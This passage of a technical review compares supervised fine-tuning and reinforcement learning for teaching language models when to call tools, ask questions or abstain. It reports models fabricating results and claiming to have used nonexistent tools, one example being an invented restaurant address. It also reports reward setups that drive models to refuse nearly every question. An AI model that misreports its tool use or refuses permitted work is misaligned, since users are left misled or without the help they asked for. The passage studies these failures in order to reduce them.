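These results are hard to compare with Ross and colleagues' SFT, even though it used data from the same source. SFT raised their 8-billion-parameter model from 49.1% to 68.2% on *When2Call*, a much larger gain than GRPO's 3.1 points, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking was already at 69% before any training and had less room to improve. The two teams' measurements also differ. GPT-4o-mini, which neither team trained, had a tool hallucination rate of 41% in Ross and colleagues' tests and 59.3% in Zhou and colleagues'.

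### Confidence in wrong decisions

Zhou and colleagues' main concern is that GRPO made the model confident in its wrong decisions. They measure confidence by *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL} = e^{L/T}$$

where $L$ is the SFT loss of the response and $T$ is its number of tokens. In the earlier example, "Which city?" had a total loss of 3.32 over four tokens, so its perplexity is $e^{0.83}$, or 2.29. A response that the model considers certain has a perplexity of 1.

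Before training, right decisions tended to have lower perplexity than wrong ones, and the two distributions overlapped by 34.50%. The overlap was 70.21% after GRPO and 35.29% after TRUST. Zhou and colleagues' introduction describes the first two figures as the share of wrong decisions made with low uncertainty, but their results section defines them as the overlap between the two distributions. The increase after GRPO therefore means that confidence became a poorer guide to whether a decision was right, not that 70% of the wrong decisions were confident.

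Reinforcement learning normally makes a model more confident, because it concentrates probability on responses that have scored well. In the AWS run, the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, fell from 0.19 to 0.12, and AWS took this as a sign of healthy training. But a developer can then no longer use low confidence as a warning, for instance to have the host software confirm a doubtful call with the user. Confident errors are also hard to train away, because few groups of sampled responses contain a right decision to reinforce.

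Perplexity is a crude measure of confidence in a decision because it averages over every token. Much of a JSON call is predictable, since the model copies the tool and parameter names from the schema. A call with a guessed city can therefore have lower perplexity than an appropriate question that the model could have worded in many ways. Zhou and colleagues list their reliance on perplexity as a limitation of the method.

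### How TRUST changes the reward

TRUST multiplies the reward for the action class by a coefficient, $c$:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{answer}} + c\,R_{\text{class}}, \qquad c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{0.1}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the average perplexity of the wrong decisions for a request minus that of the right ones. If the wrong calls have a perplexity of 1.3 and the right questions 1.1, $m$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.88. If the perplexities are swapped, so the model is more confident when it is wrong, $c$ is 0.12.

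Zhou and colleagues describe this term as a repulsive force that pushes wrong decisions toward higher uncertainty. The published formula seems to work less directly, because every rollout for a request has the same $c$, and GRPO's normalisation cancels a factor that the whole group shares. If the rollouts in a group differed only in their class reward, $c$ would have practically no effect. It can only change how much the decision counts compared with the format and the answer.

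Suppose one rollout asks a justified question in the wrong format, and another makes an unjustified call in the right format. The class rewards are 3 and 1, and the right format is worth 1. This example omits the answer reward.

| | Question, wrong format | Call, right format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $c = 0.88$ | 3 × 0.88 = 2.64 | 1 × 0.88 + 1 = 1.88 |
| $c = 0.12$ | 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 | 1 × 0.12 + 1 = 1.12 |

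Asking a question scores higher than making a call when the model's confidence is well placed, but lower when the model is confidently wrong. On this reading, the term gives the decision less weight where the model most needs correcting, which is hard to reconcile with the term's stated purpose.

The term nevertheless made a large difference in the experiments. Plain GRPO, which is the same method with $c$ fixed at 1, was 8.4 points less accurate. Removing the answer reward from TRUST lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, and removing the format reward lowered it by 4.9. Zhou and colleagues report one result for each version, so the variation between runs is unknown. The improvement may be real even if their explanation of it is incomplete.

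The model trained with TRUST called nonexistent tools about three times as often as the plain GRPO model, and its multi-turn score was still slightly below the untrained model's. It scored higher when the user left out a parameter, at 45.5% against 35.0% before training, although BFCL doesn't score the turn on which the model should ask.

Zhou and colleagues' examples include both over-calling and under-calling. In one conversation, the user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The baseline guessed Apple and added it, while the TRUST model asked which company the user meant. In another, the baseline asked the user for zip codes that one of its tools could have looked up, while the TRUST model called the tool.

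### Adding decisions to longer tasks

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues rewarded single decisions during training on whole conversations instead of in a separate stage. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 8,000 conversations, then with GRPO on about 4,000. The baseline reward, called CM2, uses a checklist to score how well the model completes the task.

For TRUST, a larger model read each conversation and labelled at most two turns where the choice of action mattered. The conversations came from tool-use data and mostly contained calls, so this model was instructed to prefer the rarer actions when several turns were equally suitable. During training, a language model judged which action the policy had taken on the labelled turns, and the decision reward was added to the checklist reward.

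| Training | *When2Call* accuracy | Tool hallucination rate | False direct answers | ToolSandbox insufficient information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 19.20 | 16.38 | 63.12 | 95.70 |
| SFT, then checklist reward | 43.75 | 75.43 | 9.34 | 55.60 |
| The same plus decision rewards, $c = 1$ | 31.43 | 65.50 | 27.14 | 96.01 |
| The same plus decision rewards, TRUST | 62.32 | 49.87 | 8.39 | 90.70 |

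With the checklist reward alone, the model became far more likely to call tools, including ones that didn't exist. Adding decision rewards at one or two turns per conversation restored most of its ability to refrain from calling tools when information was missing. But the version without the confidence term did worse on *When2Call* than the checklist reward alone, so labelling the decisions was not enough on its own.

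Zhou and colleagues take the SFT row as evidence that SFT alone is insufficient. The comparison is unfair because the SFT model is only the starting point for the reinforcement learning, and they trained it on tool-use conversations without the decision labels that the TRUST model later received. A fair comparison would also include a model trained by SFT on the labelled turns, whose annotations already contain a target answer.

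### When a question is worth asking

Without further training, a model can also decide when to ask a question. Zhou and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent, a method that considers the possible calls and argument values, estimates how likely each is, and calculates whether a question is worth asking. The calculation uses the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much better the result would be, on average, if the model knew the missing fact.

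Suppose the user writes "Convert 50 EUR to dollars", and the model gives US dollars a probability of 0.7, Canadian dollars 0.2 and Australian dollars 0.1. If a correct conversion earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, calling the tool immediately with US dollars has an expected reward of 0.7. Asking first would guarantee a correct conversion and raise the expected reward to 1, so the model should ask if the penalty for another turn is below 0.3.

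On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, SAGE-Agent scored 73.36% on *When2Call* with no tool hallucinations, slightly better than plain GRPO's 72.46%. An RLVR method therefore has to beat SAGE-Agent as well as the untrained model to justify the training. TRUST beat both, and it avoids the extra computation that SAGE-Agent needs for every request.

### Rewarding the question itself

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) reward the quality of the model's question, whereas the rewards so far treat a question as one of several action classes. They rewrote dialogues from MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection about booking restaurants, trains and similar services, to create 25,000 conversations in which the user's goal is ambiguous at some point. The model puts its reasoning and its question between separate markers. A program checks the markers, and a second language model scores the question on criteria such as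 relevance, clarity and whether it moves the task forward.

Training with GRPO and this reward raised the share of MultiWOZ tasks that the model completed from 25.63% to 46.17%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.08%. The reward didn't include task completion, so learning to ask well was enough to improve it. This is encouraging for the use of a judge model, but the training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

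The reward could also encourage needless questions. The published version gives a response the full format reward only if it contains a question, and it doesn't reward the model for recognising that it can already act. Acikgoz and colleagues report that conversations did not get longer, so this may not have caused much trouble in practice. They also focused on requests where several values are plausible (for example, booking "the Italian place" when two restaurants fit), rather than requests where a required value is missing, as in "Get the weather".

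*CLAIM* (2026) comes closer to comparing training methods, but on general questions rather than tool calls. It tests a model trained by SFT to decide when to ask for clarification, then tests the same model after further training with GRPO. The model did better after GRPO, particularly on the most ambiguous questions. This suggests that GRPO can refine a decision that SFT has already taught, but the comparison doesn't test GRPO as a replacement for SFT. A version prompted to follow the same steps, with no training, was also competitive on several measures.

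A model must also learn when it needs neither a tool nor the user. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, use "ask" to mean consulting a tool. They argue that one reward for a whole response can't show which tool calls helped, because a successful response may include unnecessary ones. Their method trains a critic on the model's rollouts to predict where the model knows enough, and credits each segment of a response separately. Given one question that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer unaided and one that needed a tool, the critic would rank them correctly 93% of the time.

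On questions the model could answer from its own knowledge, it used tools 53% less often and was 9.8 percentage points more accurate than a model trained with PPO and a single reward for the final answer. The improvement was 1.4 times as large for a 3-billion-parameter model, which has less knowledge of its own and so more to gain from recognising its limits.

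## Experiments that reward only calls and answers

Many RLVR experiments reward correct calls or correct answers but never a refusal. Two studies trained models this way and then gave them requests they could not fulfil. The models made things up more often than before training, although they had improved at the tasks they were trained on.

### Training where the right tool is always available

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that each come with the tools needed to solve them. The reward depended only on the outcome, so reporting a missing tool never earned any reward. They then tested the model on SimpleToolHalluBench, where no available tool can serve the request.

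| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate, no tool available | 34.8 | 90.2 |
| Hallucination rate, distractor tool | 54.7 | 100.0 |
| BFCL multi-turn, nothing missing | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| ComplexBench (following instructions) | 60.8 | 59.4 |

The model became better at using tools and only slightly worse at following instructions, so a general decline can't explain the extra hallucinations.

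The 90.2% hallucination rate includes both invented tools and made-up direct answers. In one test, the user asked the untrained model to look up a restaurant's address with a tool that didn't exist. The model claimed to have used it and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The judge model would have counted the invented address as a hallucination even if the model had not mentioned a tool.

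### Is reasoning the cause?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the main driver is reasoning rather than reinforcement learning in general. Their most direct evidence is a second run with the same data, reward and settings, in which the model made calls without writing reasoning first.

| Training | No tool available (%) | Distractor tool (%) | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
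| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The model that reasoned also gained more task reward, 0.23 compared with 0.06, so the two runs differ in progress as well as in reasoning. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the no-tool rate rose by 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 without. This suggests that reasoning has an effect of its own, but only if hallucination rises in proportion to reward, which nobody has established. A better comparison would use the reasoning model from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a copy every 100 steps, so they could probably make this comparison.

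Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the 8-billion-parameter model's distractor rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, about 61 more of the 296 requests. With no tool available, the rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or four more requests. Reasoning can therefore increase hallucination without further training, but both increases are much smaller than the 55-point rise after GRPO.

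Both hallucination rates also rose when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The effect therefore doesn't require learning to call tools. But this run combined reasoning with a reward for correct answers only, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Distilled models hallucinated more too. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs hallucinated on 74.3% of requests with no tool, compared with 34.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DeepSeek started from a mathematics version of Qwen rather than the instruct model, so distillation may not account for the whole difference.

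Yin and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after training, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. After training on GSM8K, similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which they take as a sign that training disrupted how the model handles tools. But after training on SynTool, similarity fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers for both kinds of input. The changes are therefore not always specific to tools, and the comparison doesn't show that they cause hallucinations.

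Ravikumar (2026) offers another explanation in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. He argues that rewarding only correct outcomes makes a model less likely to decline, and that the habit of always answering then carries over to tool requests. He ran no new experiment, but his account explains why training on mathematics could change how a model handles those requests. Both explanations could be true, since reasoning may help a model earn more reward and so strengthen that tendency. Keeping the reasoning but rewarding refusals could separate them, and the second study did this with mathematics problems.

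### Refusing unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They also used o3-mini to rewrite problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. In one example, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the user gives the average of the rest but not where the list started. A model trained only on answerable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Making up a missing fact in this way resembles inventing an argument for a tool call.

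Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. In the standard runs, all the training problems were answerable. In the modified runs, 10% were unanswerable, and "I don't know" earned the full reward on those. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused after standard training and after modified training.

| Model | Rewritten competition problems | Mathematics word problems | Factual questions |
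| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 → 73 | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 2 → 90 | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 0 → 75 | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 0 → 1 | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 |

Standard training reduced refusals, but the models had not refused very often before it. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Adding unanswerable problems therefore raised its refusal rate above the original level.

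Three of the four models reasoned and also refused most unanswerable questions once training rewarded refusal, which suggests that training a model to reason does not necessarily make it stop refusing. The evidence is less direct for tool calling, because the models had no tools.

The improvement usually came with only a small loss of accuracy. On four of the five tests with answerable problems, no model lost more than 5 percentage points. On the fifth, which had only 40 problems, the losses ranged from 3 to 10 points. The smallest model had the 10-point loss, but it had hardly learned to refuse, so the loss may be partly due to chance.

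The high refusal rates on factual questions are harder to interpret. All the questions in that test were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. Some training labels were also wrong, because about 13% of o3-mini's rewritten problems in a manual check were not properly unanswerable.

### Why refusing can only lose

If only right answers earn a reward, GRPO treats "I don't know" on an answerable problem like a wrong answer. A refusal can therefore never have a positive advantage, but a guess can if it is right.

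This is reasonable for answerable problems. But training contains only answerable problems, so nothing teaches the model to keep refusing when a problem has no answer. The direct penalty also applies only if the model sometimes refuses during training. A capable model would rarely refuse a school mathematics problem, so most of the effect in the GSM8K run probably came from reinforcing confident answers in general.

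The same incentive can encourage unnecessary calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that called tools even for trivial questions after reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success. The paper's proposed remedy includes rollouts without tools, which are used to identify requests the model could have handled alone.

SFT on calls or answers alone has a similar effect, as with the call-heavy public datasets described earlier. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 successful searches that all ended in an answer. The model never refused to answer in their tests, although it answered only 53% of the questions correctly.

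*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of the problem after both kinds of training. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the user has not mentioned its weight. Two models fine-tuned on reasoning traces abstained 24% less on average than the versions without this training. They often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the *Tülu 3* models after each stage of training and found that RLVR reduced abstention. With either method, the problem seems to be training without examples of justified refusals.

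### Results from newer models

Yin and colleagues compared several pairs of more recent models, each with a standard version and one trained for more reasoning. With no tool available, the hallucination rate rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 10.8% to 17.6% between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and from 1.0% to 4.4% for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The effect therefore appears in large models too, but is much smaller than in the original experiment. The two versions in each pair may also differ in other parts of their training.

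In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a search index the passages that answered 557 questions, then tested agents on those questions. One agent, Search-R1, never abstained. It is a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with a reward for exact answers and none for "unknown". When the search tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results, Search-R1 abstained on less than 1% of the questions. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after this message, its reasoning described a finding it had never been given.

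Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, abstained on more than 90% of the questions when given the same message. This contrast fits the reward-based explanation, but the two models also had different starting points and prompts.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions after this message. Unlike Search-R1, they could often recall the answer, and they were right on about 39% of the questions. They still gave wrong answers on 35–47%, depending on the model and question set. The experiment doesn't show which part of their training led them to abstain so rarely.

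Liu's *ToolRLA* is a counterexample, in which calls to invented tools fell from about 8% after SFT to under 1% after GRPO. The correctness part of the reward was zero if a tool name didn't exist, and the host software answered such calls with an error listing the valid names. About 5% of the SFT examples also showed the model recovering from this error. RLVR can therefore reduce invented calls when the reward gives them no credit for correctness and the environment reports them as errors. But Liu's figures cover only invented names, so they don't show whether the model would refuse when no tool could do the job.

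### How many unanswerable requests to add

The smallest model in Shi and colleagues' experiment barely learned to refuse when 10% of the problems were unanswerable. With 30% unanswerable, it refused about 90% of the time on the unanswerable tests without losing accuracy on the answerable ones. It must have sampled some refusals, at least in that run, because adding more unanswerable problems would not have helped if it had never sampled one.

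A calculation suggests why making only 10% of the problems unanswerable was too little. Suppose the model initially can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, and solves half of the answerable ones. With 10% unanswerable, always refusing earns an average reward of 0.10 and always answering earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so training would discourage refusals before the model learned when to use them. With 30%, the rewards are 0.30 and 0.35, so refusals are more likely to persist. The larger models may have been better at distinguishing the problems from the start. Counting the refusals in the first few training batches would test this explanation.

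Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that the starting model can matter more than the share of unanswerable questions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO alone and another with SFT on the 5,000 successful searches and then GRPO. All figures are percentages.

| Unanswerable training questions | Refusals, GRPO alone | Accuracy, GRPO alone | Refusals, SFT then GRPO | Accuracy, SFT then GRPO |
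| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 47.2 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 48.3 | 0.1 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 29.3 | 42.5 | 0.4 | 55.1 |
| 30 | 52.2 | 30.5 | 1.8 | 55.7 |

After SFT, the model almost never refused, even when 30% of the RL training questions were unanswerable, probably because SFT had made refusals too rare to appear in the rollouts. Without SFT, RL on the same data made the model refuse more than half of the test questions and lowered its accuracy by 17 points. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model already refuses before choosing what share of the training questions should be unanswerable.

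Adding refusals to the SFT data is an obvious solution, but too many can reduce accuracy. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), SFT data dominated by "I don't know" responses greatly reduced accuracy before reinforcement learning began. The researchers suggest limiting these responses to about 20–30% of the SFT data.

Training data for tool calling also needs to include irrelevant tools. *ASTRA* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without irrelevant tools in the prompt. The model trained with only relevant tools did not learn to reject irrelevant ones. Adding a mixture of similar and dissimilar tools worked better than adding random tools from other subjects.

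### SFT and RLVR with the same refusals

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) come close to a direct comparison of SFT and RLVR for teaching refusals in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on answerable and unanswerable questions, starting with SFT on 4,600 examples. They then trained one copy with GRPO on Shi and colleagues' data, in which about 30% of the questions are unanswerable, and another with SFT on reasoning traces that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the same data.

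The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the share of answerable questions the model tried to answer and the share of unanswerable questions it refused. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Refused unanswerable | Refused answerable | Correct on answerable | Decision accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 45 |
| Without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 | 52 |
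| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 | 74 |
| SFT throughout | 78.4 | 24.1 | 47.1 | 77 |

Training without the unanswerable questions almost eliminated refusals. Including them made the models trained with either method much better at deciding when to refuse, but each model then refused at least a fifth of the answerable questions. SFT was slightly better at deciding when to refuse, while GRPO was 10 points more accurate on answerable questions. Liang and colleagues prefer GRPO for its overall balance, which is reasonable, but their results don't show that GRPO is better at teaching a model when to refuse.

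The GRPO reward subtracted a point for refusing an answerable question. Without this penalty, the model refused 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and correctly explaining what was missing earned another 0.7. A model trained with GRPO without initial SFT refused 65.1% of the time but gave the right explanation on only 8.5% of the questions, compared with 55.1% when SFT came first. The explanation matters for tool calling because the model has to identify which value is missing before it can ask for it.

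### The cost of other repairs

A developer can also reward refusals on every question, without labelling which ones are unanswerable. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tried this with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing and 1 for a correct answer. Without prior SFT, the model refused 99.9% of the time. GRPO's normalisation helps to explain why such a small reward had this effect. On this part of the reward, a single refusal among wrong answers gets the same advantage as a single correct answer would.

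They therefore tied the reward to the difficulty of each question:

$$r_{\text{refuse}} = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

Here $p$ is the model's earlier success rate on the question, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly training encourages it to answer. With $\gamma = 0.2$, refusing earns 0.13 if the model succeeds half the time and 0.45 if it succeeds 5% of the time. Refusing is better only when the success rate is below about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model refuses too often across a batch.

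After SFT, this method reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 28%, but also reduced correct answers from 55.2% to 52.9%. This is a good trade if wrong answers are harmful. However, the developer must first run the model on every training question to estimate $p$.

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce their model's tool hallucination after GRPO. Instructing the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO, using training pairs that favoured an honest refusal when the tool was missing and a correct call when it was available, lowered that rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate from 100% to 71.4%. Both rates were still higher than before GRPO. DPO also reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34, losing about half of GRPO's gain.

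They describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. That conclusion is too strong, because they tried only two fixes and did not add requests with missing tools to the GRPO training. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that doing so could reduce capability less.

A fix for tool hallucination may also fail when the tools change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing methods for reducing tool hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. A suitable tool was always available, so they measured how often the model chose a wrong or nonexistent one. All five methods reduced these errors with the original tools but increased them by 2 to 9 percentage points when an equivalent tool had a different name. For example, Relign, which teaches models to hesitate before calling a tool,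 lowered Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 14.6% with the original tools but raised it from 50.4% to 55.2% with the renamed tools.

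## Why RLVR might generalise the choice better

If a repair stops working after a tool is renamed, the model has probably learned to react to tool names instead of reading descriptions. Training it to read the descriptions would help with calls, questions and refusals, since all three depend on comparing the request with the schemas. The belief that reinforcement learning teaches this better than SFT owes much to *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which compared the two methods on tasks without tools.

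### A card game and a navigation task

In the card game, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in the training prompts, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In the navigation task, the model follows instructions to move through city streets. Its possible moves were compass directions such as "north" in training and relative directions such as "left" in the test.

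Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then trained one copy further with PPO and another with more SFT, using equal compute. The table shows the percent accuracy under the unseen rule, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
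| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only three or four points in the card game. Most of its lead over SFT arose because further SFT lowered scores, as in *ToolRL*.

SFT was still necessary. In the text card game, every run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Llama model failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. But if the model had overfitted from too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance on the unseen rule. The model kept applying the training rule, which is unsurprising because doing so earned full reward on every training game.

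The reinforcement learning runs also let the model revise its answers after reading the checker's feedback. Accuracy on the unseen card rule rose by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.48 points with one. Some of the generalisation therefore depended on repeated attempts, which a model deciding whether to call a payment tool may not get.

A new rule in the prompt is a reasonable stand-in for a new schema. A model that has only seen weather tools that require a city must notice when another makes the city optional, and using "left" in place of "north" is like calling a renamed tool. But neither task rewards the model for asking for missing information or refusing, so the results are evidence about whether a model reads its instructions but provide little evidence about whether it recognises when it can't proceed.

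### Learning the decision instead of the wording

RLVR's advantage may come from its checker accepting any suitable wording, while much of the SFT loss can come from the wording of the reference answer. If more of RLVR's training signal comes from the decision to ask, more of what the model learns should apply to a tool that needs a differently worded question.

This predicts that RLVR will have a large advantage over SFT when the model asks a question or refuses, because those replies are free prose, and a small one when it calls a tool, because the schema and the request determine almost every token. Every request in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* needed a call, and the half-point gap there between RLVR and SFT with reasoning is consistent with a small advantage for calls.

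Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, give the idea a mathematical form. They rewrite the direction in which SFT changes the weights as if the model had sampled its own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer, and $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ is 1 if the response matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches, with the reward multiplied by one over the response's probability. The multiplier is about 28 if "Which city?" has a probability of 0.036, and a million for a longer question with a probability of one in a million. Wu and colleagues argue that such large multipliers make the model overfit to improbable reference answers.

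Their remedy, *dynamic fine-tuning*, multiplies the loss on each token by the token's current probability. They trained five models on 100,000 mathematics examples. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 15.92% to 18.01% with ordinary SFT and to 31.58% with dynamic fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B's average rose from 1.19% to 3.24% with ordinary SFT and to 4.65% with dynamic fine-tuning.

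A small change to SFT can therefore make a large difference, but it might not help a model learn to ask. The next table uses the earlier invented probabilities for "Which city?" to show how strongly each method raises the logit of each token.

| Token | Probability | SFT, $1-p$ | Dynamic fine-tuning, $p(1-p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Which" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| "city" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
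| "?" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| End of reply | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The token "Which" turns the reply into a question. It gets 53% of the total push in SFT and 15% in dynamic fine-tuning, because the modified loss gives less weight to both unlikely wording and unlikely decisions. Wu and colleagues tested dynamic fine-tuning on mathematics, code and problems with images, so its effect on tool calling is unknown.

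Wording also can't explain all of SFT's failures. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each label was a single move such as "up", so there was almost no wording to imitate. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles when the prompt used the original move names, but none when the prompt replaced those names with letters or numbers.

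### Correcting the model's own mistakes

RLVR may also generalise better because the model practises on its own errors. In a longer task, the model has to continue from situations its own earlier calls created, and SFT on perfect demonstrations never gives it this practice.

If this explanation is right, RLVR should help most with errors the model often makes during training, such as inventing arguments or calling an unsuitable tool, and do nothing about errors that never appear in the rollouts. Whether a correction carries over to a new tool depends on what caused the error. For example, learning to check which parameters are required would help with any tool, while learning that one weather tool needs a city would probably help only with that tool.

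*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with GRPO and with REINFORCE, an older algorithm used here without an advantage estimate. A wrong response earned 0, so REINFORCE did not directly lower its probability, whereas GRPO did. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task each model was trained on.

| Model and method | Following instructions | General knowledge | Countdown puzzles |
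| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 14.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 8.4 | 29.2 |

The model learned more with GRPO in all six comparisons, and far more on the arithmetic puzzles. This supports the idea that penalising mistakes helps, although GRPO also rescales the rewards, which changes the size of the updates. The test requests were the same kind as the training requests, so the experiment measured how much the model learned, not how far it generalised.

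Training on errors the model didn't make itself seems less useful. Training on Kovalenko and Redchych's program-generated errors did no better than extra SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested SimPO, which contrasts right answers with wrong ones, using wrong answers from another model. On science questions, its trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities was similar to that of SFT.

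The benefit of practising in situations the model itself created is clearest when a tool fails. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO on 6,050 simulated tasks involving places and calculations, using similar amounts of compute. They then made tools return a notice that the tool was obsolete, with the name of a replacement. The GRPO model usually switched to the new tool, while the SFT model often made up a result and carried on as if the first call had succeeded. The researchers suggest that the SFT model learned to ignore what tools returned because every call in its training examples had worked.

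### Staying close to the starting model

A model that has just finished general training can already follow instructions and read documentation. If RLVR changes the model less than SFT does, the model may keep more of these skills and apply them to new tools. Researchers usually measure this change as the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies.

The running example shows why the two methods might differ. For "Get the weather", the starting policy asks about the city 25% of the time and uses the exact words "Which city?" 3.6% of the time. The closest policy that always asks keeps the different questions in their original proportions, and its divergence from the starting policy is $\log(1/0.25)$, or 1.39. A policy that always replies "Which city?" has a divergence of $\log(1/0.036)$, or 3.32. Both policies make the right decision every time, so the extra divergence comes entirely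 from the wording.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model. SFT moves the model towards its training labels, however far they are from its original behaviour. The researchers tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool calls, with dozens of settings for each method. They compared the best SFT runs with the best reinforcement learning runs at the same accuracy on the new task, which is fairer than most designs. On all three tasks, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. For tool calls, SFT did little harm at first, but scores on the unrelated tests fell quickly as the model approached its highest accuracy.

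How far a model diverged from the starting model on the new task predicted how much it forgot. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model experiments and 96% in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits. In the digit experiment, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause forgetting, but a developer rarely knows which labels are closest.

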